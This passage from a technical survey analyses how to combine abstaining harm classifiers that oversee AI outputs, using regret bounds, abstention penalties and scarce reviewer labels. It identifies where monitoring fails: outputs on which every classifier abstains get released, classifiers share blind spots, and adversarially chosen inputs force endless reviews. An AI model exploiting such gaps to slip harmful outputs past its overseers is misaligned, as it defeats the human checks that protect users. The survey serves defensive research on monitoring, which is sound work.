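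Bergam and colleagues prove that finding the best ranking is NP-hard, even with a complete record of every loss. The problem is hard because pairwise comparisons can form a cycle. For example, the code classifier may beat the general one on the outputs both score, the general one may beat the chemistry one, and the chemistry one may beat the code one. Any ranking must overrule at least one of these comparisons, and finding the set that adds the least loss when overruled is a known NP-hard problem.

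Some special cases are easier:

- If each classifier's losses vary randomly around a fixed average, it is enough to follow the awake classifier with the best average so far, as Kleinberg and colleagues show.
- Kanade, McMahan and Bryan (2009), in *Sleeping Experts and Bandits with Stochastic Action Availability and Adversarial Rewards*, cover the case in which chance alone determines who is awake.
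- *Dying Experts* (2019) gives efficient algorithms for experts that drop out and never return, which would suit a company that is retiring old classifiers.

Ordinary abstention fits none of these cases well. A classifier abstains because of what an output contains, and that content also affects which other classifiers will misjudge the output. Kanade and Steinke identify this link between availability and performance as the source of the difficulty.

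Another option is to accept a weaker guarantee. *Adversarial Online Learning with Changing Action Sets* (Emamjomeh-Zadeh, Wei and colleagues, 2020) gives an efficient algorithm whose loss is at most *N* times that of the best ranking, plus a term of order *N*², where *N* is the number of classifiers. Because of the factor of *N*, the guarantee is useful only if the best ranking makes almost no errors. With 20 classifiers and a best ranking that makes 10 errors, the bound allows the algorithm 200 errors plus the *N*² term.

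A simpler option for a company with few classifiers is to run a separate combiner for each set of awake classifiers. Three classifiers form only seven non-empty sets, while twenty form more than a million, though most of these might never occur.

### Guarantees for kinds of output

In the example with 300 outputs, the company can also use a simpler fix, which is to add a copy of the general classifier that is awake only for chemistry answers. The regret bound then compares the combiner's errors on chemistry with that copy's 5, without counting the general classifier's errors on scripts.

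Blum and Lykouris (2019), in *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts*, use this device to protect groups of people in decisions such as loans and school admissions. For each group, they copy every prediction rule that the group wants considered, and each copy is awake only for members of that group. A sleeping-experts algorithm then does nearly as well on every group as the best rule for that group, even though a person may belong to several groups. For the company, the groups would be kinds of output, such as scripts, chemistry answers or texts in Basque. Three classifiers and ten groups give 30 copies, which makes 33 experts with the three originals. Under log loss, this raises the limit on regret from ln 3 = 1.10 to ln 33 = 3.50.

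When the company counts errors instead of using log loss, small groups of outputs need a tighter bound. The standard bound for losses between 0 and 1 is $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln N}$, where *T* is the total number of rounds and *N* is the number of classifiers. With three classifiers and a million outputs, it comes to 741. If the chemistry classifier scores only 400 of those outputs, the bound guarantees nothing for them, since the combiner can't make more than 400 errors on them anyway.

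Luo and Schapire (2015), in *Achieving All with No Parameters*, give an algorithm, AdaNormalHedge, that solves this problem. Its regret to classifier *i* grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T_i \ln N}$, where $T_i$ is the number of rounds in which that classifier was awake. In the example, this is about 21 times a constant factor. The algorithm keeps two totals for each classifier, and both change only when it is awake. $R_i$ is the combiner's loss minus the classifier's, summed over those rounds, and $C_i$ is the sum of the same differences without their signs. The weight is

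$$w_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left( e^{[R_i+1]_+^2/(3(C_i+1))} - e^{[R_i-1]_+^2/(3(C_i+1))} \right),$$

where $[x]_+$ is *x* if *x* is positive and 0 otherwise. A classifier that has beaten the combiner by 10 gets about 40 times more weight if its $C_i$ is 20 than if it is 200, because a lead of 10 is more impressive when the two have differed less in total. A classifier that is behind by 1 or more gets no weight. There is no learning rate to set in advance, which removes the difficulty that the previous section described for SAbs.

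The square-root bound relies on the algorithm seeing the loss of every awake classifier. Nguyen and Mehta (2024), in *Near-optimal Per-Action Regret Bounds for Sleeping Bandits*, study the case where the algorithm follows one option and sees only that option's loss. They prove that any algorithm with the best possible worst-case regret will have regret against some option that is proportional to the time that option is awake, so the average gap on those rounds never shrinks. Oversight provides more information, because one correct label reveals the loss of every awake classifier.

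The group guarantee holds for total errors but not for every measure a company might prefer. Blum and Lykouris prove that it can fail for a fixed average of the miss rate (the share of harmful outputs released) and the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless outputs flagged). To see why, suppose 20 outputs belong to both a code group and a chemistry group. Ten of them are harmful, and no classifier can tell which. The code group also contains 90 harmless outputs, and the chemistry group 90 harmful ones, all easy to recognise.

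If the company flags all 20, the code group has no misses and 10 false alarms among 100 harmless outputs, so its miss rate and false-alarm rate average 5%. The chemistry group has false alarms on all 10 of its harmless outputs, so its average is 50%. Releasing all 20 swaps the two averages. If the company flags a random share of the 20, the expected averages for the two groups still add up to 55%, so at least one group always does much worse than the 5% it could have had alone. If the company counts errors instead of averaging rates, the groups no longer conflict, because either policy makes 10 errors in each group. The company can still give a miss more weight than a false alarm, provided that the weights are the same in every group.

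### When one classifier is awake, or none

None of the three benchmarks is useful when only one classifier scores an input. Suppose a harmful script in an obscure programming language reaches the classifiers, and only the general classifier scores it, at 0.2. SBayes then also outputs 0.2, whether the classifier's weight was 0.170, as at the end of the earlier two-round example, or one in a million. A lone classifier's weight can't change, whatever the correct label is. The combiner and the classifier both have a log loss of 1.609, so the regret from that round is zero.

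The same thing could happen a thousand times in a row without adding to the regret, because the best ranking and the best mixture would also have to follow the lone classifier. Other rounds may provide ample evidence that the general classifier is poor, but a weight only measures how a classifier compares with the others awake in the same round.

A fallback that never abstains would give the combiner an alternative. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026), the system can always choose a label itself instead of passing the case to one of the available experts. The company could roughly imitate this by adding a dummy classifier that scores everything 0.5. If the dummy had the same weight as the general classifier, the verdict on the script would rise from 0.2 to 0.35. But a harmless script with a score of 0.2 would also rise to 0.35, because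 a constant score carries no information about the output.

If every classifier abstains, the formula for the verdict divides zero by zero. The round adds nothing to either side of the bound, so the theorem doesn't limit what happens in it. Rankings don't help either, because Emamjomeh-Zadeh and colleagues define a ranking's choice only for non-empty sets. The outcome therefore depends on the default action. If a company releases unscored outputs by default, it could release every harmful one while its combiner had zero regret.

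The size of the gap depends on how the abstentions overlap. Suppose each of three classifiers abstains on 10% of outputs. If the abstentions are independent, all three abstain on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of outputs. If all three abstain on the same outputs, the figure is 10%. If no two ever abstain on the same output, it is zero. A company that knows only each classifier's coverage can't tell which case it is in.

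Even a partial overlap in abstentions can greatly increase how often all the classifiers abstain together. Suppose all three abstain on the most unusual 5% of outputs, and abstain independently on the rest, just often enough to bring each one's total to 10%. All three then abstain on 5.01% of outputs, about fifty times the 0.1% expected under full independence. A fourth classifier that also abstained on the unusual 5% would lower this by only about 0.01 percentage points. Some overlap seems likely, since classifiers trained on similar data will tend to abstain on the same unusual outputs. A later section covers how closely AI judges agree in practice.

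Even if the three classifiers abstained independently, exactly one would be awake on 3 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 2.7% of outputs. Those 27,000 outputs in every million would have a single score, so the learned weights would make no difference to them.

### Rare harms

The bounds can also be too loose to be useful when every classifier is awake. For 20 classifiers with losses between 0 and 1 and a million outputs, 50 of them harmful, the standard bound $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln N}$ is about 1,224, an average excess loss of only 0.0012 per output. But a combiner that misses all 50 harmful outputs and makes no other error has a total loss of 50, well within the bound even if one of the classifiers is perfect.

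More data helps, but slowly. At the same rate of harm, the number of harmful outputs exceeds the bound only after about 600 million outputs, roughly 30,000 of them harmful. Assigning a larger loss to misses doesn't help. If a miss has a loss of 1,000 and a false alarm has a loss of 1, missing all 50 harmful outputs gives a total loss of 50,000, but the bound is also a thousand times larger because losses now range from 0 to 1,000.

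There is a good reply to this, which is that better bounds grow with the loss of the best classifier instead of the number of outputs. The standard algorithm Hedge follows one classifier at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and then multiplies each classifier's weight by $e^{-\eta \times \text{loss}}$. Emamjomeh-Zadeh and colleagues show that if losses lie between 0 and *R* and the best of *N* classifiers has a total loss of *L*\*, Hedge's expected loss is at most

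$$\frac{\eta R\, L^* + R \ln N}{1 - e^{-\eta R}}.$$

With 20 classifiers, *R* = 1 and η = 1, this bound is 1.58 *L*\* + 4.74. If some classifier is perfect, the combiner makes fewer than five errors on average in a million outputs. If the best classifier makes five errors, the combiner makes at most 12.6 on average, so it catches at least 37 of the 50 harmful outputs on average. Luo and Schapire prove a similar bound without a learning rate. For 20 classifiers and a million outputs, it limits the combiner to about 21 errors if one classifier is perfect.

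"Nearly perfect" is a demanding condition, however, because *L*\* includes false alarms. A classifier that catches all 50 harmful outputs but wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones makes about 1,000 errors. A combiner that released everything would make only 50, so its regret would be −950 against a classifier that any company would prefer. When all errors count equally, Hedge's bound can guarantee, at any learning rate, that the combiner catches at least one harmful output only if the best classifier makes 33 errors or fewer in the million.

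Weighting misses more heavily does help here. Suppose a miss adds 1,000 to the loss and a false alarm adds 1, so that *R* = 1,000, and η is 0.001. The classifier with 1,000 false alarms and no misses has a total loss of 1,000, and Hedge's expected loss is at most 6,321. The combiner therefore misses at most about six of the 50 on average, but it may raise several thousand false alarms.

The improved bound thus requires a classifier that almost never misses and is awake when the harmful outputs arrive. The proof for Hedge uses the kind of inequality that Freund and colleagues need for their conversion, so the same limit holds for a classifier that sometimes abstains, but only on the rounds when it is awake. If it scores 30 of the 50 harmful outputs, the bound does not cover the other 20.

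Such classifiers may be scarce in some fields. A classifier that only matched the best recall on code in POLY-GUARD, 56.1%, would itself miss about 22 of the 50. If it also raised 1,000 false alarms, and the company halved the learning rate to suit the larger loss, the bound would guarantee only that the combiner missed no more than about 37.

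## What changes if the combined system may abstain too?

The rules so far let the classifiers abstain, but the combiner must give a verdict whenever at least one classifier does. A company might also want to send some of those outputs to a reviewer, for instance when the code classifier and the general classifier flatly disagree about a script. It then has to set a penalty for abstaining, because a combiner that isn't penalized can avoid every error by never giving a verdict.

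### A fixed price for each abstention

Neu and Zhivotovskiy (2020), in *Fast Rates for Online Prediction with Abstention*, assign the combiner a loss of 1 for a wrong verdict, 0 for a correct one and a fixed *c* for an abstention, as in Chow's rule. If a wrong verdict costs the company $10 and a review costs $2, then *c* is 0.2. A fixed loss suits abstentions that escalate the output for review, but not those that release it by default, because releasing an output has the same loss as the verdict "harmless", which is 0 if the output is harmless and 1 if it is harmful.

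In their setting, every classifier answers 1 (harmful) or 0 (harmless) in every round, and only the combiner may abstain. The correct label arrives after every round, including those in which the combiner abstained. Each round has four steps:

1. The combiner computes *p*, the share of the total weight that votes "harmful", and *p*\*, the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*.
2. It abstains with probability 2(1 − *p*\*).
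3. Otherwise, it gives the verdict that has the larger share of the weight.
4. The correct label arrives, and the combiner multiplies the weight of every wrong classifier by $e^{-\eta}$, where η is the learning rate.

Suppose classifiers with 70% of the weight vote "harmful". Then *p*\* is 0.7, so the combiner abstains with probability 0.6 and flags the output with probability 0.4. It always abstains on an even split and never on a unanimous vote. The penalty for abstaining affects only the choice of η, not these probabilities.

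The random draw is essential because, as Neu and Zhivotovskiy show, an adversary can force a regret of at least *cT*/2 on any deterministic rule. For a million outputs at *c* = 0.2, that is a regret of at least 100,000. The adversary may know the company's algorithm, but not how each draw will turn out.

### Why the regret stops growing

Let *r* be the share of the weight on classifiers that are wrong in a given round. Hedge, which follows one classifier at random, has an expected loss of *r*. The abstaining combiner has an expected loss of

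$$r - (1-2c)\min(r,\,1-r).$$

In the example with *c* = 0.2, if the output is harmful, *r* is 0.3, and the option to abstain lowers the combiner's expected loss from 0.30 to 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. If the output is harmless, *r* is 0.7, and the expected loss falls from 0.70 to 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.52. The reduction is 0.18 in both cases.

That saving is enough to remove the part of the regret that grows with time. The proof compares the combiner with a quantity called the mix loss,

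$$\tilde\ell_t = -\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\!\left(1 - r_t\,(1-e^{-\eta})\right).$$

Whatever the adversary does, the total mix loss over all *T* rounds exceeds the best classifier's total loss by at most (ln *N*)/η. Hedge's expected loss can exceed the mix loss by up to η/8 in each round, or η*T*/8 in total. Lowering η reduces η*T*/8 but increases (ln *N*)/η, and choosing η to minimize their sum gives the familiar regret bound that grows with the square root of *T*.

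The abstaining combiner's expected loss never exceeds the mix loss, provided that η is at most 2(1 − 2*c*). For *c* = 0.2 the highest permitted η is 1.2, and the mix loss is then 0.196 when *r* is 0.3 and 0.560 when *r* is 0.7. The combiner's losses of 0.12 and 0.52 are below these values, while Hedge's 0.30 and 0.70 are above them. No excess builds up, so only the first term is left:

$$R_T \;\le\; \frac{\ln N}{2(1-2c)}.$$

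With 20 classifiers and *c* = 0.2, this bound is 2.5 for any number of outputs. When the combined system could not abstain, the bound for a million outputs was about 1,224.

The bound rises as *c* approaches one half. It is 7.5 at *c* = 0.4, 75 at 0.49 and 749 at 0.499. For a million outputs, the ordinary bound is lower once *c* exceeds about 0.4994. The option to abstain gives no benefit at exactly one half, as under Chow's rule. Neu and Zhivotovskiy prove that no algorithm can improve on their bound by more than a constant factor unless *c* is close to zero.

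A small regret is useful for rare harms if the best classifier is nearly perfect. If the best classifier makes five errors on the earlier stream of a million outputs, 50 of them harmful, Hedge's bound is 12.6 errors on average. The abstaining combiner's expected loss is at most 7.5, counting 0.2 for each review, so on average it makes at most 7.5 errors and requests fewer than 38 reviews. But false alarms by the best classifier weaken this bound just as they weaken Hedge's.

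The price of a review may also change, for example when the reviewers have a backlog. Neu and Zhivotovskiy show that each round in which the price is too high for the chosen η adds at most η/8 to the bound. A thousand outputs that arrive when the price is almost one half therefore add at most 150 at η = 1.2. Setting η to 0.1 would reduce this to 12.5 but raise the fixed part of the bound from 2.5 to 30. Neu and Zhivotovskiy also give a version that lowers η as high prices occur, so the company doesn't have to predict them.

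The proof relies on a gap between the combiner's loss and the quantity used to bound it. *Exploiting the Surrogate Gap in Online Multiclass Classification* (van der Hoeven, 2020) obtains such a gap without abstention. It measures the benchmark's loss with a smoother function, such as logistic loss, that is at least as large as the benchmark's number of errors, and its algorithm mixes in random guesses when it is unsure. The algorithm's regret also stops growing with time if it always receives the correct label.

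### What the price doesn't buy

Neu and Zhivotovskiy assume that the individual classifiers never abstain, but their result extends to classifiers that do. A combiner whose expected loss never exceeds the mix loss satisfies the condition that Chernov and Vovk call mixability. If the company applies the voting rule only to the classifiers that vote in a given round and leaves the weights of the others unchanged, the same limit of 2.5 holds for each classifier over the rounds in which it votes.

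This gives a partial yes to AISI's first question, whether an overseer can abstain and still have bounded regret. It is only partial because the company must learn the correct label of every output, including those the combiner declined to judge, and in scalable oversight such labels are hard to get. (The next section deals with hidden labels.)

In addition, the rule abstains only when classifiers disagree. If only one classifier is awake, *p* is either 0 or 1, so the combiner never abstains and would still release the harmful script that only the general classifier scored. It would also release a harmful script if twenty classifiers shared a blind spot and all voted "harmless".

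### Limits on mistakes and error rates

A company that can't assign a numerical penalty to abstention may still be able to set a limit on mistakes. In *SafePredict*, Kocak, Ramirez and colleagues describe an approach based on such a limit, KWIK ("knows what it knows"), which assumes that one of the available predictors is always right and aims to identify it with as few abstentions as possible.

Under one simple rule, the combiner keeps a list of the classifiers that have never been wrong. It answers when all of them agree. Otherwise it abstains, waits for the label and removes those that were wrong. The perfect classifier always stays on the list, so a unanimous answer is always correct. Each abstention removes at least one classifier, so a company with 20 classifiers has at most 19 abstentions and no mistakes.

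At the other extreme, the combiner can always follow the majority of the list. It then never abstains and makes at most four mistakes, because each mistake at least halves the list. Kocak and colleagues note that Sayedi and others studied the cases in between, where the combiner may make up to a fixed number of mistakes.

Allowing the combiner even one mistake greatly lowers the maximum number of abstentions. Suppose it follows the majority when at most four classifiers dissent and abstains when more do. Each abstention then removes at least five classifiers, and a mistake leaves at most four. After its one mistake, the combiner answers only when all the remaining classifiers agree. With 20 classifiers, this rule abstains at most five times, compared with 19 when no mistakes are allowed.

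These small numbers depend entirely on having a perfect classifier. None of the models in POLY-GUARD was close to perfect on code, so a company that used this rule for code would probably eliminate every classifier it had.

SafePredict, by Kocak and colleagues, drops that assumption and aims for a target error rate ε on the outputs that receive an answer. It wraps a single predictor, which could itself be a combiner. In each round, it chooses between that predictor's verdict and a dummy that always abstains and always has a loss of ε. SafePredict updates the weights of the two as Hedge does, and it answers with probability equal to the predictor's weight.

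Suppose ε is 5%, the learning rate is 1 and the two weights are equal. If the predictor errs, the probability of answering falls from 0.50 to 0.28. If it is right, the probability rises only to 0.51. An error subtracts 0.95 from the log-odds of answering and a correct verdict adds 0.05, so 19 correct verdicts offset one error. The probability of answering therefore has no net change if exactly one verdict in 20 is wrong.

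Let *T*\* be the expected number of answers, $w_{t}$ the probability of answering in round *t*, $w_D$ the dummy's starting weight, and $V^*$ the sum of $w_t(1-w_t)$ over all rounds. For ε below one half and the best choice of learning rate, the expected number of errors satisfies

$$\frac{\text{expected errors}}{T^*} \;\le\; \varepsilon + \frac{2(1-\varepsilon)\sqrt{V^*\ln(1/w_D)}}{T^*}.$$

Since $V^*$ can't exceed *T*\*, a company with a 5% target and equal starting weights is guaranteed an error rate of at most 6.6% after 10,000 answers and 5.2% after a million. This guarantee requires no assumptions about the outputs or the predictor. SafePredict can meet the target by refusing almost everything, but Kocak and colleagues prove that it refuses only a finite number of times if the predictor's own error rate is below the target.

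A target error rate limits selective risk, which is a poor measure when harms are rare. A predictor that answers "harmless" every time is wrong on only 0.005% of a stream with 50 harmful outputs in a million. This is far below a 5% target, so SafePredict would soon stop refusing and release nearly all the harmful outputs. A target of 0.001% wouldn't guarantee much more, because the second term in the bound can still be as large as 0.17% after a million answers. SafePredict also needs feedback on whether the predictor was right in rounds where SafePredict refused, because it updates its weights in those rounds too.

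### Abstention as an action

*Bandits with Abstention under Expert Advice* (Pasteris, Rumi and colleagues, 2024) treats abstention as one of several actions. In a bandit problem, the combiner chooses an action in each round and sees only that action's reward. Abstaining always earns zero in this setting, but the company can still set a penalty for it by adjusting the other rewards. For a penalty of 0.2, a correct verdict earns 0.2 and a wrong one loses 0.8, which gives the same 80% threshold as Chow's rule.

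The CBA algorithm doesn't require the classifiers' weights to sum to 1. If the weights of the awake classifiers add up to more than 1, the algorithm shrinks them until they sum to 1. If they add up to less, the difference is the probability that the combined system abstains. For example, if only one classifier is awake and its weight is 0.6, the system follows its verdict 60% of the time and abstains the other 40%.

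Letting the combined system abstain solves a problem that SBayes and the voting rule both have. If the general classifier is right on only 70% of scripts in obscure languages, its average reward there is 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.8 = −0.10. Its weight tends to decrease on those rounds, and the combiner abstains more often when that classifier is the only one answering. If every classifier abstains, the combiner does too.

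CBA also has a stronger benchmark than the older bandit algorithm Exp4. If the company in the earlier example of 100 scripts, 100 chemistry answers and 100 letters has only the two specialists, the code classifier makes 5 errors on the scripts, for a reward of 15, and the chemistry classifier makes 10 errors on its answers, for a reward of 10. Exp4's benchmark must divide a total weight of 1 between them, so its reward is at most 15. CBA's benchmark can give each specialist a weight of 1 because they never judge the same item, so its reward is 25.

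For any such set of weights *u*, Pasteris and colleagues prove that CBA's expected total reward falls short of the benchmark's by at most

$$\frac{\Delta(u, w_1)}{\eta} + \eta\,(12K+2)\,T,$$

where *K* is the number of actions other than abstaining, $w_1$ the starting weights, and Δ a version of relative entropy for weights that need not sum to 1. With starting weights of one half each and the best η, the shortfall for 300 outputs could be 110, which makes the bound useless against a benchmark of 25. For a million outputs in the same proportions, it is at most about 6,300 against a benchmark of about 83,000.

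### When a classifier's silence counts against it

In the sleeping-experts method, a classifier never loses weight by abstaining. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule, direct aggregation, under which abstaining can reduce a classifier's influence. The rule is designed for streams in which an adversary inserts some of the inputs (discussed in a later section), but it works for any stream.

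Each classifier answers 1, 0 or "abstain". The company picks a threshold κ below one half. If the classifiers that answer "harmful" have less than a share κ of the total weight, and so do those that answer "harmless", the combiner abstains. Otherwise, it gives the answer with more weight behind it. The weights then change as follows:

- If the combiner answered, it halves the weight of every classifier that gave the wrong answer.
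- If the combiner abstained, it multiplies the weight of every classifier that did answer by 1 + γ, where γ is a small positive number.

Suppose there are 20 classifiers with equal weights and κ is 0.1. If one flags an output and the rest abstain, that classifier has only 5% of the weight, which is below κ, so the combiner abstains and then raises the classifier's weight slightly. If two flag it and the rest abstain, the combiner flags it. If ten answer "harmful" and ten "harmless", the combiner picks one of the two, whereas Neu and Zhivotovskiy's rule would abstain with probability 1. Direct aggregation abstains when too few classifiers answer, but not merely because they disagree.

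The guarantee requires at least one classifier that makes at most *M* mistakes over the whole stream. Let *L* be the number of classifiers and *R* = 1 + ln *L* + *M* ln 2, and set γ = *R*/(2κ*T*). If *R* ≤ 2κ*T*, Blanchard and colleagues prove that the combiner makes at most 4*R*/κ mistakes and abstains in at most 8κ*T* more rounds than any classifier with at most *M* mistakes. The limit on abstentions also holds on any subset of the rounds, such as the scripts alone, although *T* still counts all the rounds.

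The proof follows the weights, as it did for SBayes. When the combiner makes a mistake, at least a share κ of the weight was on the wrong answer, so halving those weights reduces the total by at least a fraction κ/2. When it abstains, less than 2κ of the weight gave any answer, so the total grows by a fraction of at most 2κγ. A good classifier, meanwhile, loses at most *M* halvings and gains a factor of 1 + γ each time it answers while the combiner abstains. Let *D* be the number of those rounds. Because one classifier's weight can't exceed the total,

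$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\,(\text{mistakes}) + D\ln(1+\gamma) \;\le\; \ln L + M\ln 2 + 2\gamma\kappa T.$$

The right side is at most 2*R*. Dropping either term on the left gives the limit on the other.

For 20 classifiers, a million outputs and a best classifier with five mistakes, the limits are:

| κ | Mistakes, at most | Extra abstentions, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 298 | 800,000 |
| 0.01 | 2,985 | 80,000 |
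| 0.001 | 29,846 | 8,000 |

These bounds are far weaker than the regret bound of 2.5 under the fixed penalty for abstaining, and none of them would guarantee catching even one of 50 harmful outputs in a million. But the rule needs no label after an abstention and can combine classifiers that themselves abstain.

The reward for answering is also tiny. At κ = 0.1, the lone classifier in the example would have to answer in about 20,000 rounds when the others abstain before its vote could make the combiner answer. One mistake in a round when the combiner answers cancels about 18,600 of these rewards. The combiner gives the reward without knowing whether the answer was right, so keeping it small relative to the penalty protects the company from a classifier that simply guesses.

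The guarantee also does not require any answers. A classifier that abstains on every output makes no mistakes, so it always satisfies the condition, but matching its abstentions is worthless. The company needs a classifier that answers often and is almost always right.

### Errors that cannot be undone

All the guarantees above add up losses, so a good record can offset a bad mistake. This makes little sense when the mistake is approving an agent's command to delete the only copy of a database. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) studies an agent that can ask for help before it acts, in a world that never resets.

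The agent imitates a human demonstrator, who in oversight would be an expert reviewer. It starts with a set of models of how the reviewer might decide, each with a prior probability, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule whenever the reviewer decides a case. It then ranks the models by probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the models ranked above it. The agent takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the agent asks the reviewer with the remaining probability.

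Suppose three plausible models put the chance that the reviewer approves a command at 90%, 80% and 60%, and the chance of a block at 10%, 20% and 40%. The agent uses the lowest figure for each action, so it approves with probability 60%, blocks with probability 10% and asks with the remaining 30%. If every plausible model put the chance of approval at 60%, the agent would never ask, and would approve and block as inconsistently as the reviewer does.

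Because the agent uses the minimum, it can't take an action on its own with a higher probability than the reviewer would, as long as the true model of the reviewer is among the plausible ones. If the reviewer would never approve a command, neither would the agent. Cohen and colleagues show that the true model stays plausible throughout with probability at least 1 − α/*w*, where *w* is that model's prior probability. With *w* at 1% and α at 0.01%, the bound is 99%.

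Events that the reviewer would cause only rarely are harder to control. Counting the cases it passes to the reviewer, the agent can make an action more likely by a factor of up to one plus its probability of asking, and these factors multiply over time. Cohen and colleagues bound the resulting probability, but the bound tightens extremely slowly as the event becomes rarer. With the same *w* and α, two actions and a million rounds, the bound is informative only for events whose probability under the reviewer is below roughly $e^{-1.7\text{ billion}}$, which in practice means events the reviewer would never cause.

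The limit on questions is also very loose. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking in round *t* and *A* the number of actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \theta_t^3\right] \;\le\; \frac{A}{\alpha^{3}}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

The sum is finite, so the agent asks less and less often. But with the numbers above and a million outputs a day, the bound would allow it to ask at least half the time for about 100 million years. Cohen and colleagues suggest a training period in which the reviewer decides every case, so that the true model starts with a higher probability. If that raised *w* to 50% and the company set α at 0.5%, the 100 million years would fall to 21.

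Their simulation went much better. An agent with about half a million models learned to recommend restaurants to three clients, each of whom would quit if they noticed a wrong pattern of recommendations. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the agent asked for help about 487 times on average, or on roughly 4% of the requests, and no client quit. But the simulation was built so that the agent's set of models included the true one, and the clients' tastes never changed.

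Cohen and colleagues name two main weaknesses. The agent's set of models must include the true model of the reviewer, which they consider infeasible in many settings, and the company must set α well below the prior probability of a model it doesn't know. Their bounds on how events unfold also assume that an action has the same consequences whether the agent or the reviewer chose it.

The reviewer must also be reliable and answer in time. An agent that imitates a careless reviewer learns to be careless, and asking that reviewer gives no protection. Neu and Zhivotovskiy's model implicitly makes a similar assumption by treating the loss from abstaining as fixed. If the staff time for a review counts as a loss of 0.2 and the reviewer is wrong on 10% of the escalated outputs, the actual loss from abstaining is 0.3, and the regret bound for 20 classifiers rises from 2.5 to 3.7. If the reviewer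 is wrong on 30% of them, the loss is 0.5 and the advantage of abstaining is gone. Reviewers will probably make more errors on escalated outputs than on ordinary ones, since the combiner escalates the outputs on which the classifiers disagree.

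## How can the combiner learn when correct labels are scarce or missing?

Most of the guarantees so far assume that the company eventually learns the correct label of every output, including those on which the combiner abstained. A company with a million outputs a day can't afford that many reviews. It will see some labels and not others, and its combiner can go badly wrong if it ignores why some labels are missing. Three arrangements are common:

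- Under full feedback, the correct label arrives after every output.
- Under censored feedback, it arrives only when the combiner gives a verdict. A company is in this position if it withholds the outputs on which the combiner abstains and learns from users' complaints about the rest.
- Under review-only feedback, it arrives only when the combiner abstains, because only then does a reviewer look.

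### When abstaining hides the label

Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues (2017), in *Online Learning with Abstentions*, study censored feedback, where the combiner follows one classifier in each round. If that classifier gives a verdict, the combiner receives the correct label and can use it to evaluate every classifier. If the classifier abstains, the combiner incurs a fixed loss *c* and learns nothing about the classifiers that would have answered.

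This can bias the record. Suppose half of the outputs are scripts and half are letters, and an abstention has a loss of 0.3. The code classifier abstains on letters, while the general classifier always answers. These invented figures give their average losses:

| | Scripts | Letters | True average | Recorded average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| General | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

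The general classifier is better overall. But if the stream begins with scripts, the code classifier's average loss is 0.10 and the general classifier's is 0.25, so the combiner follows the code classifier. When letters arrive, the code classifier abstains and the combiner receives no label, so the general classifier's average still covers only scripts and stays at 0.25. The code classifier's average rises only to 0.20, so the combiner never switches. Over a million outputs, this adds 50,000 to the combiner's loss.

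Giving a bonus to rarely observed options, as many algorithms do, doesn't remove the bias here. Every script provides another observation of the general classifier, so its bonus shrinks.

Choosing the classifier at random solves the problem. Suppose the code classifier has 95% of the weight and the general classifier 5%. When a letter arrives, the combiner follows the general classifier with probability 5%, and sees the label only when it does. Cortes and colleagues' algorithm EXP3-ABS then multiplies the general classifier's loss by 20, to make up for the 95% of such rounds in which the combiner sees no label. This correction, called inverse-probability weighting, makes the recorded loss equal the true loss when averaged over the random draws.

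For *N* classifiers and *T* rounds, the expected regret of EXP3-ABS is at most $\sqrt{2(c^2+1)\,T\ln N}$. With 20 classifiers, a million outputs and *c* = 0.2, this bound is about 2,500, roughly twice the standard full-feedback bound of 1,224.

Cortes and colleagues offer a second algorithm, UCB-GT, for streams whose outputs all come from one fixed distribution. While it follows classifier A, it updates the record of classifier B only if A rarely abstains on outputs that B would answer. In the few rounds when A does abstain on such an output, UCB-GT records a loss of zero for B, which makes it more likely to try B again. In the example, the code classifier abstains on half of the outputs that the general classifier answers, so UCB-GT would update the general classifier's record only in rounds when it followed that classifier. On ten datasets, with 2,000 classifiers and 10,000 rounds, UCB-GT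 had lower regret than a standard bandit algorithm. On most of the datasets, its regret was close to that of an algorithm that saw every label.

### When only abstaining reveals the label

A company that escalates its abstentions to reviewers has the opposite problem. The reviewers label the outputs on which the combiner abstained, but nobody checks its verdicts on the rest. If the combiner abstains only when the classifiers seem unsure, the company may never discover that a classifier is confidently wrong.

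Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021), in *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, therefore make the combiner abstain at random on some outputs that it could have judged. Their algorithm, VUE, keeps a list of the classifiers that no reviewer has yet caught in an error, and handles each output as follows:

1. If every classifier on the list responds in the same way, the combiner does the same.
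2. Otherwise, it abstains with probability *p*. The reviewer's label then removes from the list every classifier that gave a wrong verdict.
3. If it doesn't abstain, it gives any verdict that a classifier on the list has given.

Suppose there are 20 classifiers and *p* is 2%. Each time a classifier is wrong about a disputed output, there is a 2% chance that a reviewer catches it. Each classifier can therefore cause at most 49 mistakes on average before it leaves the list, and all 20 together can cause at most 980. The random abstentions add at most 20,000 reviews per million outputs on average. Gangrade and colleagues prove a similar limit on mistakes, with larger constants, that holds with high probability.

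Halving *p* halves the extra reviews and doubles the limit on mistakes. Gangrade and colleagues show that this trade-off is unavoidable, because the product of any two such limits must grow at least in proportion to *T*.

The benchmark is the error-free classifier that abstains least. As with direct aggregation, the guarantee is useless if only a classifier that always abstains meets that standard. None of the 600 classifiers in the experiments, which covered images and gas-sensor readings, was error-free, so the experiments used a modified rule that removed a classifier only when its observed error rate exceeded a set tolerance. With this rule, the combiner abstained about as often as the most accurate classifier, or less often, and made few additional mistakes.

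Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* that under review-only feedback, an adversary can force any algorithm to have regret proportional to *T*, which seems to contradict the conclusion above. Suppose each output has a severity between 0 and 1 and is harmful above some unknown cutoff. If a reviewer has called 0.4 harmless and 0.6 harmful, the adversary sends an output with severity 0.5, then keeps choosing the midpoint of the remaining gap. The combiner must either pay for a review nearly every time or keep guessing.

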